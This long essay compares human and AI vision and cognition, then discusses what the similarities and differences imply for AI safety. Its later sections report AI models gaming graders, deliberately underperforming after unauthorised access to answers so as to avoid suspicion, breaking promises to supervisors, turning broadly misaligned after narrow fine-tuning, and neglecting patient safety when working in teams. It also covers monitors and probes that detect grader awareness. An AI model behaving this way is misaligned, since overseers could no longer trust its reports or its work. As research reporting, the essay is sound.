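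Suppose two observers each identify 80% of a set of pictures correctly. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They will therefore agree on 68% by chance, and only agreement beyond that counts:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If they agree on 84% of the pictures, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A κ of 0 is the chance level, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains the values in between. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce their level of agreement. In the example, copying half the answers would raise the share of pictures that both get wrong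 from 4% to 12%, which is what 84% agreement requires.

A high κ doesn't prove that two systems work the same way, and a large difference in their accuracy keeps κ low however they work. If a person is right on 72% of the pictures and a network on 95%, κ can't exceed 0.24, even if the person misses every picture that the network misses.

### From 2020 to the newest models

In the first results, the networks' mistakes had little in common with people's. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average κ was 0.331 between pairs of people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard vision network. It was 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, a recurrent network that led Brain-Score at the time, and 0.711 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50. So despite its brain-inspired design and very high brain score, CORnet-S made mistakes much more like ResNet-50's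 than like people's.

Some of that contrast came from the method. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* applied the same measure to category decisions decoded from monkeys' neurons and from networks. The average κ was 0.13 between networks and monkeys, 0.22 between the monkeys and 0.23 between networks. The study attributes part of the low agreement between people and networks to differences in accuracy, and the extremely high agreement among networks to biases in how the networks turn activity into labels.

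Klein and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of 52 networks with people and found that people still agreed with each other more than any network agreed with them. The differences between networks were much less certain. Any of the top ten models on Brain-Score's version of the test could have been second best. On a harder set of distorted pictures, *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of κ between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models.

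On one task, a few of the newest commercial models have reached the human level of agreement on errors. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, asked 45 models to name objects from 80 black silhouettes and compared their mistakes with those of ten people. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those reached the average κ between two people, 0.49. The four scored between 0.54 and 0.59, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. However, each model was compared with the group's average, and the most typical person scored 0.62 against the other nine. The other 30 models may have fallen short partly because of their accuracy, since the highest κ a model can reach is lower when it makes few mistakes.

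Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reached a less favourable result with photographs grouped by how much the distortion impaired people. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Models trained on both pictures and text were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks made fairly human-like errors when the distortion was mild, but under heavy blur or noise their κ fell almost to zero. They may have resembled people under mild distortion while relying on different cues that usually lead to the same answer.

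These two studies are compatible because Xu and colleagues tested older and smaller models, such as CLIP, and because silhouettes remove most of the cues on which people and networks differ. On present evidence, artificial systems can make human-like errors, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee them.

Models also share mistakes with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same answer. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, as did models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. We would expect the first result if models converge, but it could also arise from shared training text or because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone who knows the subject.

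### Texture and shape

The best-known difference between human and network vision is that people rely more on shape, and less on texture, than networks trained on ImageNet do. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and asked people and networks to name the object. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22% of the time.

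The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The same design can therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending on its training data.

Classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs turned out not to require much information about shape. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures scored 83% on ordinary photographs, while one trained on ordinary photographs scored 16% on repainted pictures. This is close to what the contravariance principle predicts, since the solution to the harder task also works on the easier one and is more like the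 human solution.

Later work has found several faults in the original test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, note that the texture covered the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raises the shape score of an unchanged network.

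Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, had 88 people identify the shapes and textures separately. The participants agreed well on the shapes but poorly on the textures, so people may have chosen shape partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was. The score also doesn't measure how much a network recognises. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

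Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict by removing one kind of information at a time. They disrupted small-scale shape by cutting each picture into a grid of 36 tiles and shuffling them, and reduced texture by smoothing the surfaces while keeping the edges. The table shows what fraction of its original accuracy each observer kept.

| Observer | Tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|
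| People | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP | 76% | 95% |

The basic network's performance fell far more when small-scale shape was removed than when texture was removed. Most of the test pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified very confidently, so they may not be typical. The dispute is also partly about definitions, because a short piece of contour can count as a local shape or as part of a texture. In both studies, older networks depended on small details more than people did. Modern training reduced the difference, and CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, came very close to people.

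Other work suggests that some of the difference comes from the images networks are trained on. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that started out blurred and changed as a child's vision does. One version of ResNet-50 came close to matching people's preference for shape, and another came nearly as close with a modest loss of accuracy.

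Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test pictures before giving them to a large version of CLIP, without training it further. In the table below, Imagen is an image generator that other researchers had used as a classifier, and ViT-22B is a very large vision network.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape chosen | Accuracy |
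|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |

Imagen's human-like results led some researchers to suspect that the brain, too, recognises objects with a model that can generate them. But Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues shrank CLIP's pictures in the same way, its error consistency rose to 0.35, higher than Imagen's.

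Their explanation is that people in these experiments see each picture for a fifth of a second, too briefly to take in much fine detail. The networks did receive that detail. When the blur removed it, about half of the gap in error consistency disappeared, so that half reflects eyes and exposure times more than how either system recognises objects. CLIP's shape score rose from 60% to 96% with no change to its weights, so such a score can't be a fixed property of a network's mechanism.

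### Pictures altered to fool a network

An adversarial example is an input with a small change designed to make a network answer wrongly. A photograph of bananas can be changed too slightly for a person to notice, yet the network may label it a crocodile. Such cases show that the network's answer depends on something that hardly affects a person's, even when both label ordinary photographs correctly.

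Images altered to fool neural networks can also mislead people to some extent. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes an experiment in which people saw altered pictures only briefly. They made more mistakes than with unaltered pictures, but the alterations might simply have spoiled the images. A second condition therefore offered two labels, both wrong. People chose the label that the alteration was meant to suggest more often than they otherwise would have. Some of the image features that influence a network must therefore also influence people, at least when they see a picture briefly.

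That effect is much weaker than the one on networks. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) suggest a strict standard for a human equivalent: a small change to any picture should be able to make a person see any chosen object. Nudging a hurried guess between two wrong labels falls well short of this, and pictures that are merely hard to recognise don't count either.

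However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to networks, because similar weaknesses in people would be hard to find. To build an adversarial example, a program calculates how each pixel affects the network's answer and changes the pixels accordingly. Nobody can do that calculation for a person, whose answers also vary from one trial to the next. Still, the alterations that fool networks barely affect people, and that difference would remain even if people had weaknesses of their own.

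### Judging which things are alike

Mistakes are rare on easy tasks, so researchers also compare judgements that have no right answer. A common test is to pick the odd one out of three objects. With enough of these choices, researchers can work out which properties of the objects the choices depend on.

Changde Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million such choices from a language model and a multimodal model, covering 1,854 objects. They summarised the choices with 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret, and the objects formed groups much like those in human judgements. Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) compared people with a vision network in a similar way and found that the network's dimensions reflected mainly visual properties, while people's reflected mainly what the objects are and what they are for.

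Language probably explains much of this contrast. People write about dogs as animals and hammers as tools, so a model trained on text can learn people's groupings instead of arriving at them independently.

Athreya and Malladi tested newer models on 500 of these trios. Always choosing the same position matched people's usual choice 39% of the time, and people's own choices were about 86% consistent on retesting. The best vision network, CLIP, matched people 50% of the time, and ten of the 23 commercial models did better than CLIP. But none of the seven smaller, openly available vision-language models did better than always choosing the same position.

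Those small models contain vision networks of the same general kind as the ones that did better on their own, so a poor answer may show only that a model failed to use what it represents. The ranking of models also changed a great deal with the task, so there seems to be no single scale of human-likeness. DINOv2 was the best vision network at picking the odd one out of three colours, but only average with objects.

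### A model of human choices

Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) went further and trained a language model on human behaviour. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, in almost every experiment predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than existing psychological models. It also handled some tasks that differed from its training tasks.

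Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that it proposes no mechanisms of thought, and that the same method could fit any data, including data no mind produced. On this view, Centaur is a unified model of behaviour, not of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that testing outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. It argues that Centaur's supporters assume functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by the roles its states play, not by what it is made of.

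The first objection seems stronger. Even a functionalist cares about the roles of a system's internal states, which its choices alone don't reveal. Like the models trained on brain recordings, Centaur also isn't evidence of convergence, because it was trained to match people.

A good predictor can still be useful to psychologists. If Centaur predicts people's choices in an experiment much better than the leading theory does, the choices contain a pattern that the theory has missed, though psychologists would have to find out separately what produces it.

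### Findings from vision psychology

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the broadest behavioural case against networks in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). They argued that most benchmarks test how well a network predicts responses to a large set of pictures. Many features vary together in such a set, so a network can predict well for the wrong reasons, for example by using image backgrounds to predict the responses of IT neurons. Psychologists instead change one feature at a time to find out which ones people use. Bowers and colleagues concluded that, judged by such experiments, networks accounted for almost none of the findings of vision psychology.

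Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, not a single hypothesis. If a network trained on ImageNet relies on texture, that counts against that network, and researchers can change its data, design or objective and test it again. Later research on the texture result supports them. But their reply also makes the framework hard to refute, because it can survive the failure of any particular network.

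Another defence of networks, which Klein and colleagues note, is that no other models can take in an image and match people's accuracy on tests such as ImageNet. A psychological theory may explain one illusion very well but make no predictions about an ordinary photograph. Wichmann and Geirhos call networks valuable tools and promising, but not yet adequate, models of human object recognition.

Both sides can cite results from recent models. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) describes a test in which observers say which of several numbered dots a slanted line would hit if it continued. People tend to choose a dot too far down. On an index where 0 is correct, people averaged 4.15, while five models, including GPT-5.5, erred further in the same direction, averaging between 4.91 and 7.78. But when the right answer is the first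 dot, every wrong answer lies in that direction, so a model that is simply bad at following lines could appear to have the illusion.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives some reason for that suspicion. Its 85 problems, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions, require looking around a picture carefully. Three people averaged 96%. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models in July 2026, solved 11% of the problems and none in 11 of the 17 categories. Newer models may do better, but the result fits the argument by Bowers and colleagues that tests chosen to isolate one visual ability can reveal large differences between people and models that seem to see equally well.

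### How much data people and models need

Children also learn from far less data than language models do. A child hears roughly 100 million words while learning a language, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. Even allowing for tokens usually being a little shorter than words, the model received more than 100,000 times as much language.

This shows that children and language models learn differently, or start from different places, but the raw ratio exaggerates the difference. A child also sees, touches things and gets responses from other people, and has a brain already shaped by evolution. The model learns many languages and many facts that no child knows. A fairer comparison would use models trained on about as many words as a child hears, like those Hosseini and colleagues tested.

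Learners that learn differently may still end up using the same method. One person may need ten exercises to learn column addition and another a thousand, and both may then add in the same way. The amount of data a learner needs matters more for predicting how it will behave in new situations. Many rules fit a small set of examples, so a child who learns from only a few must already favour some rules over others. A network without those preferences may need a great deal of data to rule out the alternatives, and may still learn one that its data never contradict.

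With enough training data, a network can prefer shape over texture about as often as people do without making the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues cite children aged four to six who chose shape over texture 88% of the time, against 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on more than a million photographs. ViT-22B, which was trained on a far larger collection, reached 87%, but its error consistency with adults was only 0.26, slightly lower than CLIP's.

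## What likeness or difference means for safety intuitions drawn from humans

When people decide whether to trust an AI system, they often rely on what they know about other people. We trust a colleague with a new task because they know what would count as harm, have behaved well before and can explain their decisions. Human-derived safety intuitions are expectations that an AI will understand, generalise, explain itself or be motivated as people are. Each expectation requires the AI to resemble people in a different way. For instance, a network whose representations match a brain's may understand us well and still have goals that no person has.

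### Meaning what we mean

An instruction not to cause harm works only if the system applies the word "harm" to roughly the same things as the person who gave the instruction. Expecting this requires convergence in representations but not in algorithms.

The best-known reason to expect such agreement is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. Each molecule in a litre of gas has its own position and speed, but the gas affects the rest of the room almost entirely through its temperature, its pressure and a few other summaries. Wentworth claims that everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and that very different minds will learn roughly the same ones because the world determines what they are.

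Wentworth and David Lorell have worked out conditions under which two systems can translate each other's concepts. Suppose two batches of 1,000 flips come from the same biased coin. Anyone who knows the coin's bias learns nothing more about one batch from the other, and either batch is enough to estimate the bias closely. Two systems that predict the flips equally well may record the bias differently, one as a percentage and the other as odds, but either can be converted into the other.

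Temperature probably meets these conditions better than harm does. People can agree on every physical fact about a boxing match or a cruel joke and still disagree about whether it is harmful, so the concept of harm depends partly on what people care about. A language model may still learn the concept from human writing, but then it would resemble ours because it was copied, not because any capable mind would discover it.

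Ordinary training doesn't always give networks human concepts, even simpler ones. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, asked people and vision networks to pick the odd one out of three pictures. When the pictures came from broadly different categories, the networks made people's most common choice 36–57% of the time (chance is 33%). One network represented lizards as close to some plants and fruit because they have similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

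The researchers then trained the networks on human judgements. Collecting enough would have been expensive, so they adjusted one large network to imitate people's choices and used it to label a much bigger set of photographs. Training on these labels raised the other networks' agreement on broad categories to 66–69%. A typical person agreed with the majority of other people 62% of the time. The networks also became less certain about the choices that took people longest.

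Making the networks' representations more human-like also improved their performance on other tasks. After seeing one example of each category, they classified pictures more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons, and their accuracy on photographs that networks usually get wrong rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The original training had not produced the human categories in these networks, which counts against strong convergence, but the networks could learn them without any change of design.

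Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied something closer to concepts like harm. People rated the morality of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and judged how similar the actions were to one another. In each of 1,000 rounds, a simple learning program then chose among ten of the actions and received roughly the morality rating of its choice as a reward. The program started with only a table of similarities between the actions, taken from a language model, and no information about morality. It predicted similar rewards for similar actions.

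For a new action, one version of the program estimates the reward as

K*ᵀK⁻¹y,

where y lists the ratings it has received, K holds the similarities among the actions already rated, and K* holds their similarities to the new action. Suppose stealing sweets has a rating of −1 and stealing a wallet −2, on a scale where 0 is neutral. If their similarity to each other is 0.5 and their similarity to stealing a bicycle is 0.6, the estimate for the bicycle is 0.6 × (−1 − 2)/(1 + 0.5), or −1.2. The program can then avoid stealing the bicycle without trying it first. With a similarity of 0.1 instead of 0.6, the estimate would be only −0.2.

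Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with similarities from about 20 language models. The better these matched people's similarity judgements, the more moral the program's choices were among actions it had not tried before (a correlation of 0.63). The same was true when the reward was honesty (0.41), fairness (0.35) or most of the other qualities tested. There is weaker evidence that human-like representations make a system safer while it is learning. For four of the ten qualities, including morality and compassion, the program tended to make slightly more bad choices during learning when the match was closer. When nine chat models played the game themselves, the correlation between the closeness of the match and reward was only 0.1, probably because most of them already avoided nearly all the immoral actions.

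Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient for learning human values, and their formula shows why. If every rating changes sign, so that the program earns rewards for wrongdoing, every estimate changes sign too, and stealing the bicycle scores +1.2. The same human-like similarities would then make the program better at finding new ways to do wrong. Human-like representations therefore help a program learn human values and their opposites equally.

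### Good conduct in new cases

Someone who has been honest about money for years will probably be honest about a new kind of expense claim. We expect this partly because people draw similar lessons from similar experience, so we can expect the same of an AI only if its algorithms, especially those it learns with, have converged on ones like ours.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe a model that learned something very different from what its training seemed to teach. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment about it. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also began to answer unrelated questions by asserting that AIs should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology or giving dangerous advice. On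 a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none before training. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Few people would expect a programmer who hides flaws in software to start praising Nazis as a result, but the model trained on insecure code did. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code itself. The effect also appeared in a model that had never been trained as an assistant, so it doesn't depend on that training.

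One plausible reading is that the model had learned from human text what malicious people tend to say and do, and that the insecure code shifted it towards that whole pattern. The concept linking bad code to cruelty would then be human, but the model would have learned unlike a person, since a few thousand examples of one fault don't usually change an adult's conduct in every area of life. The models trained on insecure code also seemed unlike a person in other ways. They usually kept refusing openly harmful requests, and they gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code.

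*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that misalignment can also pass from one model to another through numbers. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, had it generate number sequences, and trained another model on those sequences. The second model could still become misaligned after they removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect depends on both models starting from the same or a closely matched network, which suggests that the numbers carry quirks of that network rather than a meaning any reader could find. A person who copied out the same numbers would learn nothing about how to behave.

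The researchers chose training data for these experiments that would cause problems, so the results don't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong. But they show that a developer can't safely predict what a model will learn from examples by asking what a person would learn from them.

### Explanations and reasons

When a colleague explains a decision, we usually treat the explanation as evidence of how they made it. We can treat an AI's explanation the same way only if the process that produces it depends on the process that produced the answer. Human-like wording isn't enough to show this. The model that described carrying the 1, for example, had added in another way.

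People don't fully meet this standard either. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice. A model that explains itself as people do could therefore still mislead us, and might itself be wrong about its reasons.

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering may do better, because the answer can depend on that reasoning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied actions that models take to get a good score from the grader, the automatic process that evaluates their outputs. They tested two snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during training, on tasks designed to bring out this behaviour. The snapshots reasoned explicitly about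 graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without reasoning explicitly about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues also cite a result from the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

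Written reasoning can also be surprisingly frank. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Mythos model, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, giving as its reason that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Finding a bad reason in a model's written reasoning is fairly good evidence of a problem, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

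### Knowing our values and sharing them

Expecting an AI's motives to resemble ours assumes that its goals converge with ours, which none of the similarity measures test. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that we should not expect this convergence. In their account, training favours whatever drives happen to produce good scores, and these may be very different from what the developers wanted.

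Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is evolution, which favoured ancestors who passed on their genes but produced people who like sweet things and invented sweeteners with no calories. They think an advanced AI could know exactly what people value and still have no drive to provide it. They also take little comfort from an AI's human-sounding conversation, since an actor who learns to imitate drunks doesn't become drunk.

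Steven Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into a large part that learns almost everything from scratch, including the cortex, and a smaller part that supplies innate drives, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. Developers might reproduce the first part and write their own replacement for the second. The resulting AI could learn and plan much as people do but have no compassion, unless someone had also built in the drives from which compassion develops. Byrnes therefore thinks we could infer little about an AI's goals even if its learning algorithms fully matched the brain's, and he considers finding out how human social instincts work to be a safety problem.

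Language models complicate both arguments because they learn from text full of human motives. Some 2026 studies look for traces of these motives inside the models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes directions in a model's activity that separate one emotion from another. When the researchers pushed the activity towards joy or anger, the tone of the text changed to match. Three raters who didn't know which emotion was being targeted unanimously confirmed the change. The directions therefore help to produce emotional text. However, pushing towards joy worked much better than pushing towards anger, which reduced the output mostly to garbled swearing.

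*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) objects that a model needs some such directions to predict what an angry character will write, whether or not anything in the model works like anger. It proposes a more demanding test, in which an emotion that belongs to the system should depend on the system's own history and circumstances, and not only on the emotions in its training text. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) adds that transferring single directions between models doesn't show that a group of related emotions keeps its structure and effects. It therefore compares six emotions together, using directions taken from both text and images. Models could pass this test of shared emotion concepts without sharing any motives.

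Even thoroughly human motives would not make an AI safe. People lie, hold grudges and abuse power, and part of what restrains them is that they live among others of roughly equal strength and can't copy themselves. An AI with the same motives might lack those restraints. In the preprint of their vision study, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) make the milder point that human judgement is full of flaws and contradictions, so perfect agreement with it "may not always be desirable". The worst answers that Betley and colleagues recorded were quite human too, in that people have written similar things.

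### What reinforcement learning changes

A language model first learns to imitate human text. Developers then usually train it with reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more likely whether or not a person would have produced them. This second stage could weaken motives and habits the model copied from people.

It can also change traits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. When selection is in simple proportion to reward, the equation is

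change in a trait's average = covariance of reward and trait / average reward.

Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and 60% of those earn a reward of 1, compared with 40% of the others. Dividing the covariance between confidence and reward (0.05) by the average reward (0.5) gives 0.1, so one round of selection raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 60%, even though the grader ignores tone. In the study's simulations, traits absent from the reward function also spread when they were positively correlated with rewarded quality, and declined when the correlation was negative.

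Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's old habits instead of changing them. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models trained only on a body of text hedged their choices much as the text did. Reinforcement learning made them more decisive and closed 74–95% of the gap in reward between them and the best possible strategy. But when models rarely succeeded by switching to another option during training, reinforcement learning strengthened the original habit.

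The most direct evidence on motives comes from the o3 snapshots. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues made the grader and the developers disagree, because a model that serves the grader behaves the same as one that serves the developers when both want the same thing. They trained one copy of each snapshot on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

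In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke the promise far more often in the first case, whereas a model that followed its developers' wishes would have broken it more often in the second. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

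The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the snapshots increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices between the other authorities changed much less, so the shift was specific to the grader and not a growing tendency to follow whatever the documents described.

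Models that had learned to cheat on tests showed the same tendency. On one coding choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. In a similar version of Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

It is less clear that this makes a model less human, since students also learn to write what the examiner likes, and the experiment compared snapshots with one another, not with people. But the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it read in the documents about scoring, and we wouldn't trust a person whose honesty worked that way. The study covers a single training run that left out the safety training developers normally add, and it used mostly short programming tasks, so released models may behave differently.

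Theory doesn't yet show how far the trend will go. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, because pleasing the grader works in every environment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any will arise. Either way, a model's resemblance to people after learning from text is poor evidence about its motives after a long period of reinforcement learning.

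### Social failings

People who behave responsibly alone often fail to act in groups. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85% of participants reported a stranger's apparent seizure when they thought nobody else could hear it, but only 31% did when they thought four others could. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. If teams of AI agents fail in the same way, managers might be able to use the same remedies they use for people. The agents could fail this way without having brain-like mechanisms, but whether the remedies work may depend on what causes the failure.

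*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program could treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients within budget, but 28 of them had sepsis. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

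Teams of agents gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaved alone, or in one kind of team, was a poor guide to how it behaved in another kind of team.

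In the transcripts of the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it endangered patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. These differences may explain why teams were less safe. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant after Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for the three behaviours. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

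The researchers tried a range of remedies that would look sensible in a human organisation:

| Remedy | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work, with or without a focus on safety | Unreliable |
| Every programmer is personally responsible for safety | Unreliable |
| Programmers must report concerns to the manager | Unreliable |
| Group chat | Partial improvement for two models |
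| Written safety specification | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One programmer leads on safety and may change any file | Worked for three models, uneven for two |
| Safety lead and written specification together | Worked reliably |

Appointing a safety lead made agents test the program and fix problems more often. The written specification didn't have this effect, but seems to have worked by making their decisions more cautious. Combining the two was also the most reliable remedy on the news task, although for one model it closed only part of the gap.

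The safety lead's success fits what we know about people, since first-aid instructors teach bystanders to point at one person and tell them to call for help. But the agents' failure to act may have a different cause from people's. Srinivasan and colleagues note that developers train models to follow instructions closely and stay within their assigned task. An agent trained this way could leave a problem unaddressed without any human-like sense of shared blame. This might also explain why making everyone responsible worked less well than giving one agent both the duty and the authority to act. The study used only Claude models, so we don't know whether the same remedies would work for others.

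### Reading a network with a neuroscientist's tools

Neuroscientists decode information from brain activity, and silence or stimulate parts of the brain to see what changes. These tools can work on an AI only if its activity has structure they can pick out, but that structure doesn't have to match a brain's. Expecting the tools to work on AI therefore assumes less convergence than it seems to.

Grader awareness is a good example because the brain has no obvious counterpart to it. Højmark and colleagues describe results from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Researchers used linear probes, which read information from activity as a weighted sum of units, and found that the model represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in. This difference grew during training. When researchers pushed the activity against the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour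 changed and its reward fell. They had used a tool much like those used on brains to find something important that the model had not written down.

The same tools can also mislead. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running three video games. They found transistors whose removal stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. This could suggest that those transistors are specific to that game, but no transistor is. The mistake was easy to spot because engineers know exactly how the chip works, but nobody understands a large language model that well. *Functional Emotion Without Character* adds that linear probes can miss mechanisms that are spread over many units or depend on context.

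Results are easier to interpret when a network's concepts are close to ours, because researchers usually have to guess what to look for and then name what they find. The dimensions that vision networks share most widely are examples of such concepts.

Mineault and colleagues argue in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) that the brain is worth studying because people can perceive the world robustly, explore it fairly safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. Their seven proposals include training AI systems on brain data, working out which objectives the brain optimises, and adapting neuroscientists' methods to study networks. They acknowledge that humans also fight wars and reason badly, so they want to copy only particular abilities.

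Most of this programme would be unnecessary if capable networks became brain-like without help. It makes most sense if networks can learn human-like structure but often don't, as Muttenthaler and colleagues found in vision. But making a network perceive as people do doesn't give it human motives, so the proposal to work out the brain's objectives is closest to what Byrnes considers missing.

Reinforcement learning could make all these tools harder to use. Højmark and colleagues wrote their documents about graders, users and developers assuming that the model represents these roles roughly as people describe them. They warn that much more reinforcement learning could change a model's representations into forms that are hard to express in ordinary documents. A probe trained to find a human concept might then find nothing, even if the model had an orderly concept of its own.
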